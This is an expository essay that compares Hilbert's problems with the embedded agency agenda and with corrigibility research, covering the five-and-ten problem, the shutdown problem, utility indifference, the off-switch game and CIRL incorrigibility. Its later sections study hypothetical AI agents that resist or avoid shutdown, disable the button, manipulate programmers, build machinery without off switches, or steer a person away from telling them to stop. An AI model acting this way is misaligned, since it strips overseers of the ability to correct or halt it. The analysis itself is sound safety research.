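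They could do all this without understanding why the proof works. In late November nobody had published a version for human readers, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and Alpöge said that the widely reported figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke. So if a problem is sharp enough, people can recognise an answer before they have learned anything from it. Hilbert valued problems mainly for the methods they produce, and mathematicians still do. Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The theta lifts may be such a connection.

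### Disputed answers to the second and thirteenth problems

In his second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. He used "arithmetic" to mean the theory of the real numbers, which fill the whole number line. Mathematicians could already show that geometry was consistent if arithmetic was, so Hilbert wanted a "direct method" for arithmetic itself. He didn't say exactly which forms of reasoning such a proof could use.

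This omission has left experts divided over how Hilbert's question was answered. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of whole-number arithmetic, using a kind of induction stronger than the ordinary induction of that system. Some experts say Gödel answered Hilbert's question negatively, since a consistency proof is of little use if it needs stronger assumptions than the theory it is meant to secure. Others find Gentzen's induction convincing enough to count his proof as a positive answer, at least for whole numbers.

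Grattan-Guinness recounts that Giuseppe Peano stood up after Hilbert's lecture in 1900 to say that his colleagues had essentially solved the second problem. Hilbert had just presented it as open, so the two leading logicians had no agreed test for what counted as a solution.

The thirteenth problem looks much more exact. It concerns the equation

$$f^7 + xf^3 + yf^2 + zf + 1 = 0,$$

whose solution $f$ depends on three quantities, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Some functions of three variables are easy to build from functions of two. To get $x + y + z$, one adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$ to the result. Hilbert thought the seventh-degree equation was too complicated for this, and asked for a proof that no finite combination of continuous functions of two variables would produce its solution. (A function is continuous if it has no jumps.)

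In 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold showed that Hilbert's expectation was wrong. Every continuous function of three variables on a cube is such a combination. In Kolmogorov's version the only function of two variables is addition, and everything else has a single variable:

$$F(x,y,z) = \sum_{q=0}^{6} \Phi_q\big(\phi_{q,1}(x) + \phi_{q,2}(y) + \phi_{q,3}(z)\big).$$

The functions $\phi$ are continuous but extremely jagged, and they are of little help in solving equations. Hilbert had come to the question from algebra, noting that equations of the fifth and sixth degree can be reduced to cases with two parameters using no operation more complicated than extracting roots. Some mathematicians therefore think the real question is about algebraic functions, which arise from solving polynomial equations. That version was still open in 2025. Others reply that Hilbert wrote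 "continuous" and that the question he wrote has been answered. The problem as printed passes all three tests of sharpness, and the dispute is about its fidelity to the question that motivated it.

### Problems that name a direction

Hilbert knew that not every problem on his list was a definite question. He introduced the twenty-third by saying that he had so far tried to mention problems "as definite and special as possible", but wanted to close with a general one. The task was to further develop the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or surface that minimizes or maximizes some quantity. He thought the subject was underrated and partly blamed a shortage of modern textbooks. Grattan-Guinness wonders why, in that case, Hilbert didn't ask for the same thing in every branch of mathematics.

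The fourth problem starts from the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. This can stay true when distance is defined differently. Hermann Minkowski had described a geometry in which the points at equal distance from a centre form another rounded surface, such as a slightly inflated cube, instead of a sphere. Hilbert found another example, and said that the "construction and systematic treatment" of all such geometries seemed desirable. His student Georg Hamel soon showed that there are an enormous number of them. Later mathematicians had to add further conditions before they could classify any large family of them, and they have never agreed on which classification would solve the problem. Grattan-Guinness counts this entry as a proper single problem, but it seems too loosely stated for that.

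### The sixth problem and the motion of fluids

In his sixth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to axiomatize physics as they had geometry, starting with probability and mechanics. He also suggested a narrower task, which was to work out the mathematics of Ludwig Boltzmann's sketch of how the motion of countless atoms might produce the smooth motion of a fluid. Grattan-Guinness doubts that the sixth entry is a problem at all, and suspects that Hilbert did not yet know much physics in 1900.

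Kolmogorov dealt with the probability part in the 1930s with a short list of axioms that mathematicians still use: probabilities are never negative, the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. *Hilbert's 6th Problem* (2013), a review of the physics part, described the axioms of probability and of equilibrium statistical physics as essentially complete, but the step from the mechanics of atoms to Boltzmann's theory as still far from rigorous.

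Part of the difficulty was working out what to prove. In a box with sides of length 1 that contains $N$ hard balls of diameter $\varepsilon$, a ball that travels a distance of 1 sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of roughly $\varepsilon^2$. It hits the balls whose centres lie in the tube, so it has about $N\varepsilon^2$ collisions. Boltzmann's equation is supposed to hold when there are very many very small balls. But if $\varepsilon$ shrinks too fast as $N$ grows, the balls hardly ever meet, and if it shrinks too slowly, they collide all the time. Harold Grad realized that $N\varepsilon^2$ has to stay constant. Until then, as Carlos Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves*, nobody could formulate this step as a clear mathematical question.

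After Grad stated the problem precisely, Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws in 1975, but only for short times. The derivation depends on colliding balls being nearly independent. Balls that have already affected each other, directly or through other balls, may no longer be independent, and this can happen in more ways over longer times. Short times were not enough for Hilbert's purpose, because getting from Boltzmann's equation to the equations of fluids involves letting the collision rate $N\varepsilon^2$ grow without limit, which requires Boltzmann's equation to hold for longer and longer times.

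Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, overcame this obstacle. They tracked the possible collision histories and showed that repeated encounters make a negligible difference on average, even in a closed box where the balls cannot disperse. Their derivation works for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They then combined it with earlier results to obtain the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work.

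Deng and colleagues say that they resolve the part of Hilbert's sixth problem that concerns deriving fluid equations from Newton's laws by way of Boltzmann's theory. Kenig agrees, and specifies that the result is for a rarefied gas of hard spheres. This restriction is serious. The balls fill a share of the box proportional to $N\varepsilon^3 = (N\varepsilon^2)\varepsilon$, so if $N\varepsilon^2$ is fixed, that share shrinks to zero as the balls get smaller. With a million balls and $N\varepsilon^2 = 1$, they fill less than a thousandth of the box, whereas the molecules in a glass of water are practically touching.

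*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the result describes a rescaled gas and not a true fluid, and that the sixth problem remains open in full generality. The objection is right about liquids such as water. It is less convincing as a reading of Hilbert, who asked for the limiting processes that Boltzmann had indicated, since Boltzmann's equation describes dilute gases. But Hilbert also wrote of the "laws of motion of continua", which would include liquids and solids, so his words support both readings. The rest of his request, for axioms for physics in general, has no obvious end, and he made it before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

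### Were the vague entries less fruitful?

| Problem | What Hilbert wanted | Sharpness in 1900 | Status in December 2026 | Work it led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A proof that arithmetic is consistent | Moderate: no agreed methods of proof | Disputed since Gödel (1931) and Gentzen (1936) | Proof theory, the incompleteness theorems |
| 3 | Tetrahedra of equal base and height that do not cut into matching pieces | High | Dehn found them in 1900 | A theory of cutting and reassembling solids |
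| 4 | A study of geometries whose shortest paths are straight | Low | Partial classifications, no agreed end point | Work on general notions of distance |
| 6 | Axioms for physics | Low | Probability done; fluid equations derived for dilute gases; the rest open-ended | Modern probability, rigorous kinetic theory |
| 8 (Riemann hypothesis) | A proof about the zeros of the zeta function | High | Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026 | Much of the theory of prime numbers |
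| 10 | A process for deciding whether equations have whole-number solutions | High, except for the word "process" | Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that none exists | Links between computability and number theory |
| 13 | A proof that a certain function needs more than two variables | High, with doubtful fidelity | False for continuous functions (1957); the algebraic version is a separate question | Ways of building functions from simpler ones |
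| 23 | Further development of the calculus of variations | Very low | No end point | Hard to separate from the growth of the field |

Vagueness does not seem to have made these problems less fruitful. The sixth led to at least as much mathematics as the third, which Dehn settled almost immediately. Hilbert didn't judge importance by sharpness either. He had time to present only ten problems in Paris, and he chose the second and the sixth but not the third or the tenth.

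Eight entries are a small sample, and all of them benefited from Hilbert's name. Grattan-Guinness complains that Hilbert often listed areas instead of problems and seems not to have thought carefully about what a problem is. This complaint concerns only how Hilbert defined the problems, but Grattan-Guinness also suspects that the list's glamour distorted the priorities of twentieth-century mathematics. If so, some of the work on the vague entries shows only that a famous list attracts attention. The twenty-third problem is especially hard to assess, because the calculus of variations might well have flourished without it.

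The sixth problem is the best evidence that a vague request can be useful, but the progress came after someone had turned part of it into an exact question, as Grad did for gases, or had supplied exact axioms, as Kolmogorov did for probability. For gases, Hilbert's request was also less vague than the problem's title. Physicists already had Newton's laws and the equations of fluid motion, and Boltzmann had suggested a way to derive the second from the first. Mathematicians had to work out the derivation, but they knew what it should start from and what it should arrive at.

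## What do the embedded agency writings ask for?

The embedded agency writings ask for a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in. Like Hilbert's list, they mix exact questions with looser requests, and several requests are for a concept that the authors think nobody has yet. The two main documents are the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein and *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first published as a series of posts in 2018.

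### The 2014 list

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria. Each problem had to be one that researchers could make progress on right away and that few people were already working on. It also had to matter for aligning AI systems in particular, not just for making them more capable, and be too risky to leave to an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which uses proofs to check that software does what it should, because plenty of people already studied it.

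They ended up with six topics and gave a reason for each:

- Realistic world-models. To say how well an agent would do in reality, one has to say which worlds it might be in and how to score it there.
- Decision theory. Nobody can justify trusting a system to make good decisions without saying what a good decision is.
- Logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. An agent can know exactly how a machine works and still not know what it will do.
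- Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. If an AI system improves itself, the result depends on how well the early version reasons about the later ones.
- Error-tolerant design. Programmers will make mistakes, and a capable system may have incentives to resist correction.
- Value specification. People can't write down everything they care about, so the system has to learn it.

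These headings cover fourteen "technical problems". One of them, ontology identification, concerns goals defined in terms the agent no longer uses. Suppose programmers give a system the goal of producing as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system later models the world with quantum physics, it needs some way to find the atoms, and so the diamonds, in its new model.

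### From a list to one puzzle

Demski and Garrabrant kept most of the 2014 agenda's problems but reorganised them. They put logical uncertainty under world-models and grouped Vingean reflection with value learning and corrigibility. They also added a heading for conflicts inside an agent.

The larger change was in the problems' purpose. In a comment on the forum version of *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the series, Garrabrant described the new version as having "one central curiosity based goalpost" instead of a set of seemingly independent problems. The old version listed things that would be useful to know about aligning AI, whereas the new one presented a single mystery with many parts. Garrabrant thought both versions contained the same problems because researchers had found them by looking for what they didn't understand. If so, the 2014 agenda also began with confusions, although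 it reads like a list of technical problems chosen for their usefulness.

In *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI explains why the series doesn't justify each puzzle by its use. MIRI's worry was that developers would build powerful systems while thinking about them with the wrong basic concepts. Readers who expect a practical justification tend to look for a direct link between a puzzle and a particular way an AI system might fail. They may suppose, for example, that researchers study logic because they expect future AI systems to be written in it. MIRI's other reason is that people who think only about practical impact are more tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a firm conclusion.

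A drawback of this approach is that curiosity is hard to argue against and a central mystery has no obvious stopping point. With the 2014 agenda, a reader could reject an item by arguing that future AI systems won't need it. When a reader asked what the other major parts of the alignment problem were, however, Garrabrant answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out." His comment also quotes a story by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about a puzzle involving robots in a maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant preferred to prove everything he could about the robots until he found a solution. Working forwards like this can succeed, but outsiders will find it hard to judge how much progress has been made.

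### Agents outside and inside their environment

In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant explain the central mystery with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the real world. Her brain is a physical object like the things around her, and it is far too small to hold a complete model of the world. She can also change herself, for better or worse.

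AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is already a good theory of Alexei. It extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that also acts. AIXI gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It discards programs that conflict with what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the programs that remain.

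AIXI can't represent Emmy's situation. It considers only computable environments, and no computer can run AIXI, so it can't consider a world that contains something like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXIs meet, the true environment is not among those that either considers.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Researchers have since formalized some of these features. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent. But it still describes the agent's capabilities by its inputs and outputs, so it doesn't seem to capture the lack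 of well-defined channels.

### The four areas

The four features suggest four areas of research, which Demski and Garrabrant regard as parts of the same problem. One of these, decision theory, is about how an embedded agent chooses. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and pick the press with the highest score. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is one more fact about the world. Decision theory also includes the question of how an agent should reason about an action it provably won't take.

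The problem of embedded world-models is how Emmy should learn when no hypothesis she can hold is fully correct. Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predict well. Even if the truth is missing from the set, no hypothesis in it can beat the learner's total prediction score by more than a fixed amount, which is 10 bits for a hypothesis that starts with probability 1/1,024. But the learner may shift its confidence between hypotheses for ever, and may get causes badly wrong, which matters a lot to someone who has to act.

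Robust delegation covers Emmy's relations with her future self and with anything she builds. How can she make sure that a more intelligent successor will pursue her goals? She can't check in advance everything it will do, because if she could, it wouldn't be more intelligent than she is. The successor has a problem too, since it has to respect the goals of someone who may be confused about what she wants. (Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler achieve its goals.)

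Subsystem alignment is about conflicts within an agent. People often solve a hard problem by searching through many solutions, and a solution may itself pursue goals. Evolution favoured organisms that reproduced, and it produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception. The question is how to run a powerful search without producing something that works against the searcher.

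### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent can go badly wrong when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that uses conditional probability may have to evaluate $0/0$, but one that relies on proofs can do worse. It can prove that it would get nothing by taking the ten, and so take the five.

Vladimir Slepnev constructed the original example of such an agent, according to Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple version. Let $A$ be the agent's choice and $U$ the money it gets. The universe is a short program that pays 10 if $A=10$ and 5 if $A=5$. The agent is also a program, and it has the full text of both. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

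$$(A=5 \to U=x)\;\land\;(A=10 \to U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks safe, because one wouldn't expect a proof that the five is better. But consider the statement

$$P:\quad (A=5 \to U=5)\;\land\;(A=10 \to U=0).$$

The second half sounds false. In standard logic, however, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If the agent takes the five, "$A=10$" is false, and anything at all follows from it, including $U=0$. The agent's proof system can therefore reason as follows:

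1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$ that the agent can find.
2. The agent will then take the five, because $P$ says that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0.
3. The universe will pay 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent will not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

This doesn't yet show that $P$ *is* provable. The missing step is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it can prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

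$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

The system has proved $\Box P \to P$, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem is surprising but follows from Gödel's 1931 result about consistency proofs. Suppose a system $S$ proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". Adding "not $P$" to $S$ as an assumption gives a larger system that can prove that $S$ does not prove $P$. But $S$ proves $P$ exactly when adding "not $P$" leads to a contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, no consistent system of this kind can do that, so the larger system is inconsistent, which means that $S$ proves $P$.

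Real agents can't search for proofs without limit, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. The agent hasn't proved anything false, either. It can also prove that it would get 10 by taking the ten, and the two statements about the ten conflict only if the agent takes it.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the second step. The agent might first find the sensible proof that the ten is better, act on it and never reach $P$. This objection fails against Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which keeps searching after it finds a proof in favour of the ten. But the objection does show that they designed the agent with a bias, which they admit. A fairer agent, which acts on the first comparison it can prove, starting with short proofs, will take the ten here. But if the universe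 is a more complicated program that does the same thing, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the fairer agent can fail too.

Fallenstein points out that an agent that relies on proofs avoids this problem if it only looks for an action that provably gets it at least, say, seven dollars. The problem comes from comparing an action with its alternatives, which this agent never has to do, because it only needs a true statement about the action it takes.

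Another remedy is to "play chicken with the universe", as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes. The agent first checks whether its proof system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. A system that proves only truths can therefore never prove that the agent won't take the ten, which blocks the spurious argument. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed, in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises, that this is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour for one class of simple agents. The rule prevents the absurd choice, but does not explain what the agent should believe about the bill it doesn't take.

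Löb's theorem also makes robust delegation difficult. An agent might want to trust a successor that uses the same proof system, on the grounds that whatever the system proves is true. But if the system could prove this about every statement, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including false ones. This is one reason MIRI's researchers cite the theorem often. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

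### Reasoning about logical impossibilities

Someone who says "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" imagines a world much like this one in which a physical fact is different. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has to imagine that a logical fact is different. It is a program without random input, so its choice follows from its text just as 391 follows from 17 × 23. If it takes the five, asking what would have happened if it had taken the ten is like asking what else would be different if 17 × 23 were 392. Demski and Garrabrant call such questions counterlogicals, and most existing accounts of "what would have happened" don't cover them.

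Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an even simpler case. A program always outputs "Low", and the options High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. A method that looks for provable consequences can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and so can also prove that "Medium" would pay 3. It may then recommend Medium as the best choice. They ask which laws of logic would have to fail for the program to do something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. They admit that it isn't clear these questions are meaningful. (Some critics of agent foundations think they are not.)

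Making the agent a little unsure of what it will do does not solve the problem, because the agent can still avoid an action for a silly reason even when all the probabilities are well defined. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent would have to be broken to go right, so it expects going right to be a disaster and avoids it.

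A better idea is to have the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. Garrabrant notes in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this is the probabilistic counterpart of playing chicken. It helps in many cases, but an action taken once at random may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Suppose an employer can read an applicant's program before hiring a security guard. A guard who steals once at random might go unpunished, but an applicant whose program includes regular theft would never be hired.

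Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They call the difficulty technical, not philosophical, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This is good evidence that people can reason usefully about statements that may be impossible, but weaker evidence about the agent's case, because the agent may have a proof that the statement is impossible, while the mathematicians don't yet know whether it is.

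### Sharp questions and missing concepts

Each of the four areas contains at least one sharp question and at least one request for a concept. For each area, the table shows how one example of each kind does on the three tests of sharpness.

| Area | Question | Fixed terms | Agreed test for an answer | Open to people without the authors' intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Does the proof-searching agent take the five? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
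| Decision theory | What would happen if an agent did what it provably won't do? | No | No | Partly |
| World-models | Can learning players all give each other's true strategies some probability from the start? | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| World-models | How can an agent keep its goals when its basic picture of the world changes? | No | No | Partly |
| Robust delegation | How much can an agent that optimizes only mildly overestimate its choices? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
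| Robust delegation | What would make a smarter successor trustworthy? | No | No | Partly |
| Subsystem alignment | How long must one watch a program to be sure it will never print 0? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsystem alignment | How can a search avoid producing something with goals of its own? | No | No | Partly |

"Partly" means that anyone can propose a formal answer, but judging it takes intuitions that not everyone shares. In decision theory, for example, suppose two identical programs play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, holds the other player's choice fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $2p+1$, so the theory recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake,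 because identical programs must make the same choice and would both do better by cooperating. But many decision theorists think defecting is rational even against an exact copy, so they would reject a theory that MIRI would count as progress because it recommends cooperation.

The sharp question about world-models comes from game theory. If both players in rock-paper-scissors could predict each other's next move, both would win, which is impossible. So it isn't obvious that the learners in a group can all give some probability to the truth about one another. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. For a long time they had only limited solutions, but Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein published a general one in 2016. It uses an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including ones that consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause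 a paradox. The solution passes the agreed test, but its agents have unlimited computing power, which Emmy lacks.

Taylor also proposed the method behind the sharp question about delegation. An agent that picks the plan with the highest score is likely to pick one whose score is badly wrong. A "quantilizer" instead picks at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a set of plans that people have reason to trust. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and their scores are too high by $10 on average, or $10,000 in total. In the worst case, all of that error is in the top ten plans. An agent that picks from the top 1% then overestimates its choice by $1,000 on average. In general, if the average error is at most $c$ and the agent picks from the top fraction $f$, it overestimates by at most $c/f$ on average. This bound is precise, but it gives no way to find a trustworthy set of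 plans or to estimate $c$. On delegation in general, Demski and Garrabrant say that a successor might be malicious, and that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

For subsystem alignment, they imagine programs that print 1 again and again, some of which will eventually print a catastrophic 0. To be certain by watching alone that a program of length $L$ is safe, one would have to wait as long as the slowest program of that length that does print a 0. This waiting time grows faster than any computable function of $L$, and so does the average over all programs of that length. The theorem is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone. It is less informative about how often AI training produces programs that misbehave only after a long delay, because training doesn't pick programs at random. It also leaves open what should count as an "optimizer", a term that Demski and Garrabrant admit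 is ambiguous.

Demski and Garrabrant have a standard for the theory as a whole. Because of AIXI, they feel they really understand Alexei, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. This gives other researchers some idea of what an answer might look like. But nobody has yet stated Emmy's problem exactly, whereas Hutter could state Alexei's exactly before he solved it.

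## Has corrigibility become a sharp problem?

Since 2015, researchers have turned corrigibility into at least half a dozen exact problems and solved several of them. But these problems differ, and none covers all of the original idea.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea, calling an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such a system lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them do so. It doesn't try to deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also stays correctable when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

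Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal, because it would then achieve less of its present one. If deception and tampering are penalised but the system would still gain by misleading its programmers, it has a reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element. They wanted a system that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

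### The shutdown problem

To make a start, they cut out a small piece of the idea and called it the shutdown problem. An agent acts once, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a normal goal, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal, which rewards shutting down safely. Both are utility functions, meaning that they give each outcome a number, and the agent maximizes the number it expects. The task is to combine them into one utility function that meets five requirements:

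1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues the normal goal.

The simplest combination scores the agent by the normal goal if nobody presses the button and by the shutdown goal if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its normal goal and 2 from shutting down, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 6. If disabling the button lowers its score by only 1, it expects 9 from doing that, so it does. If the reward for shutdown is raised from 2 to 20, the agent prefers shutdown, and if it can't reach the button it may do something alarming so that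 the programmers press it.

Somewhere in between, the agent doesn't care. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference that finds this point and keeps the agent there. It adds a correction to the shutdown goal:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action, $U_N$ is the normal goal, $U_S$ is the shutdown goal and $E$ is the expected value. In the example the correction is $10 - 2 = 8$, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction depends on the action. If an action raises the expected value under the normal goal to 1,000, the correction for that action is 998.

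Soares and colleagues proved that this agent obeys the button and will not give up any of its normal goal just to change the chance of a press. They also proved that it has no reason to keep the button working in anything it builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the button lowers the value it expects from its normal goal from 10 to 9.99. If it does this, shutdown is worth 2 and the correction adds 7.99, so the agent expects 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. If it doesn't, shutdown is worth, say, −1,000, because the machinery would keep running with nobody in control. But the correction rises to 1,010, so the agent expects 10 in either case. It therefore chooses not to make the machinery obey the button, however small the gain and however bad the result of a failed shutdown.

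Another failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The corrected utility always equals what the agent would expect *given that nobody presses the button*. If the agent only watches, that is 5. If it builds the arm, that is 10, because the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

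Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might deal with the coin, but the machinery looked harder to them. An agent that behaves exactly as if it had only the normal goal until someone presses the button won't put any resources into preparing for a press. If it should put some in, the five requirements don't specify how much.

Causal indifference, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016 and later analysed in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), seems to handle both cases. The agent imagines an outside intervention fixing the button as pressed, then one fixing it as unpressed, and adds up how well it does in both situations. It no longer treats an unpressed button as evidence about the world. Building the arm now gains nothing, since fixing the button doesn't affect the coin. With the machinery, the agent expects $9.99 + 2 = 11.99$ if it pays and $10 - 1{,}000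 = -990$ if it doesn't, so it pays. It would pay anything up to 1,002, a limit the designer sets by choosing the numbers in the shutdown goal. But the agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

### Why an uncertain robot might leave its switch alone

Indifference is fragile, and it would be better if the agent had a positive reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found one in *The Off-Switch Game* by changing the agent's goal. Their robot tries to satisfy a particular person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

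Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If the person knows which case is real and chooses sensibly, waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The incentive to leave the switch alone is therefore 4. In general it is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U], 0\},$$

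where $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. With a rational person, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has no incentive to switch itself off either.

The game also helps explain why the 2015 agents were indifferent at best. If the robot treats the person's decision as a random event, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. Waiting can be better only when the decision carries information about whether the action is good.

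The result weakens as people become less reliable. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot bypasses anyone who is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, they think a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a version in which the person first communicates a preference. In that version, if the person isn't fully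 rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined a system meant to maximize people's inner satisfaction that doesn't know what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Its programmers could correct its beliefs about what satisfies people, but not their own mistake of telling it to maximize satisfaction.

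*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of objection. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) An action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but the action looks good under every possibility it considers, so it has no reason to obey when the person tells it to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the person's expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$, so the person loses on average, whatever instructions they give.

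If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can get 0.9 on average by asking for the safe alternative and shutting down any robot that does something else. But this works only while the robot can't avoid the situation in which someone can give the command, because a faulty robot will avoid it if it finds a way. Carey also tried giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, and it then shut down even when it was working properly.

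Carey's examples don't contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, because the theorem assumes that the goals the robot considers include the true one and that the robot weighs them correctly. But people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where such an assumption has failed, so the examples matter more for corrigibility than the theorem does.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt tried to define what it takes for a person to be in control of an agent, whatever its design. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time someone spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person never tells it to stop, or open a new chat window after being told to stop. Their definition, shutdown instructability, has three conditions. The agent is obedient if it shuts down on request, along with any agents it has created. It ensures vigilance if the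 person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping, given the information they have. It is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Without the last condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

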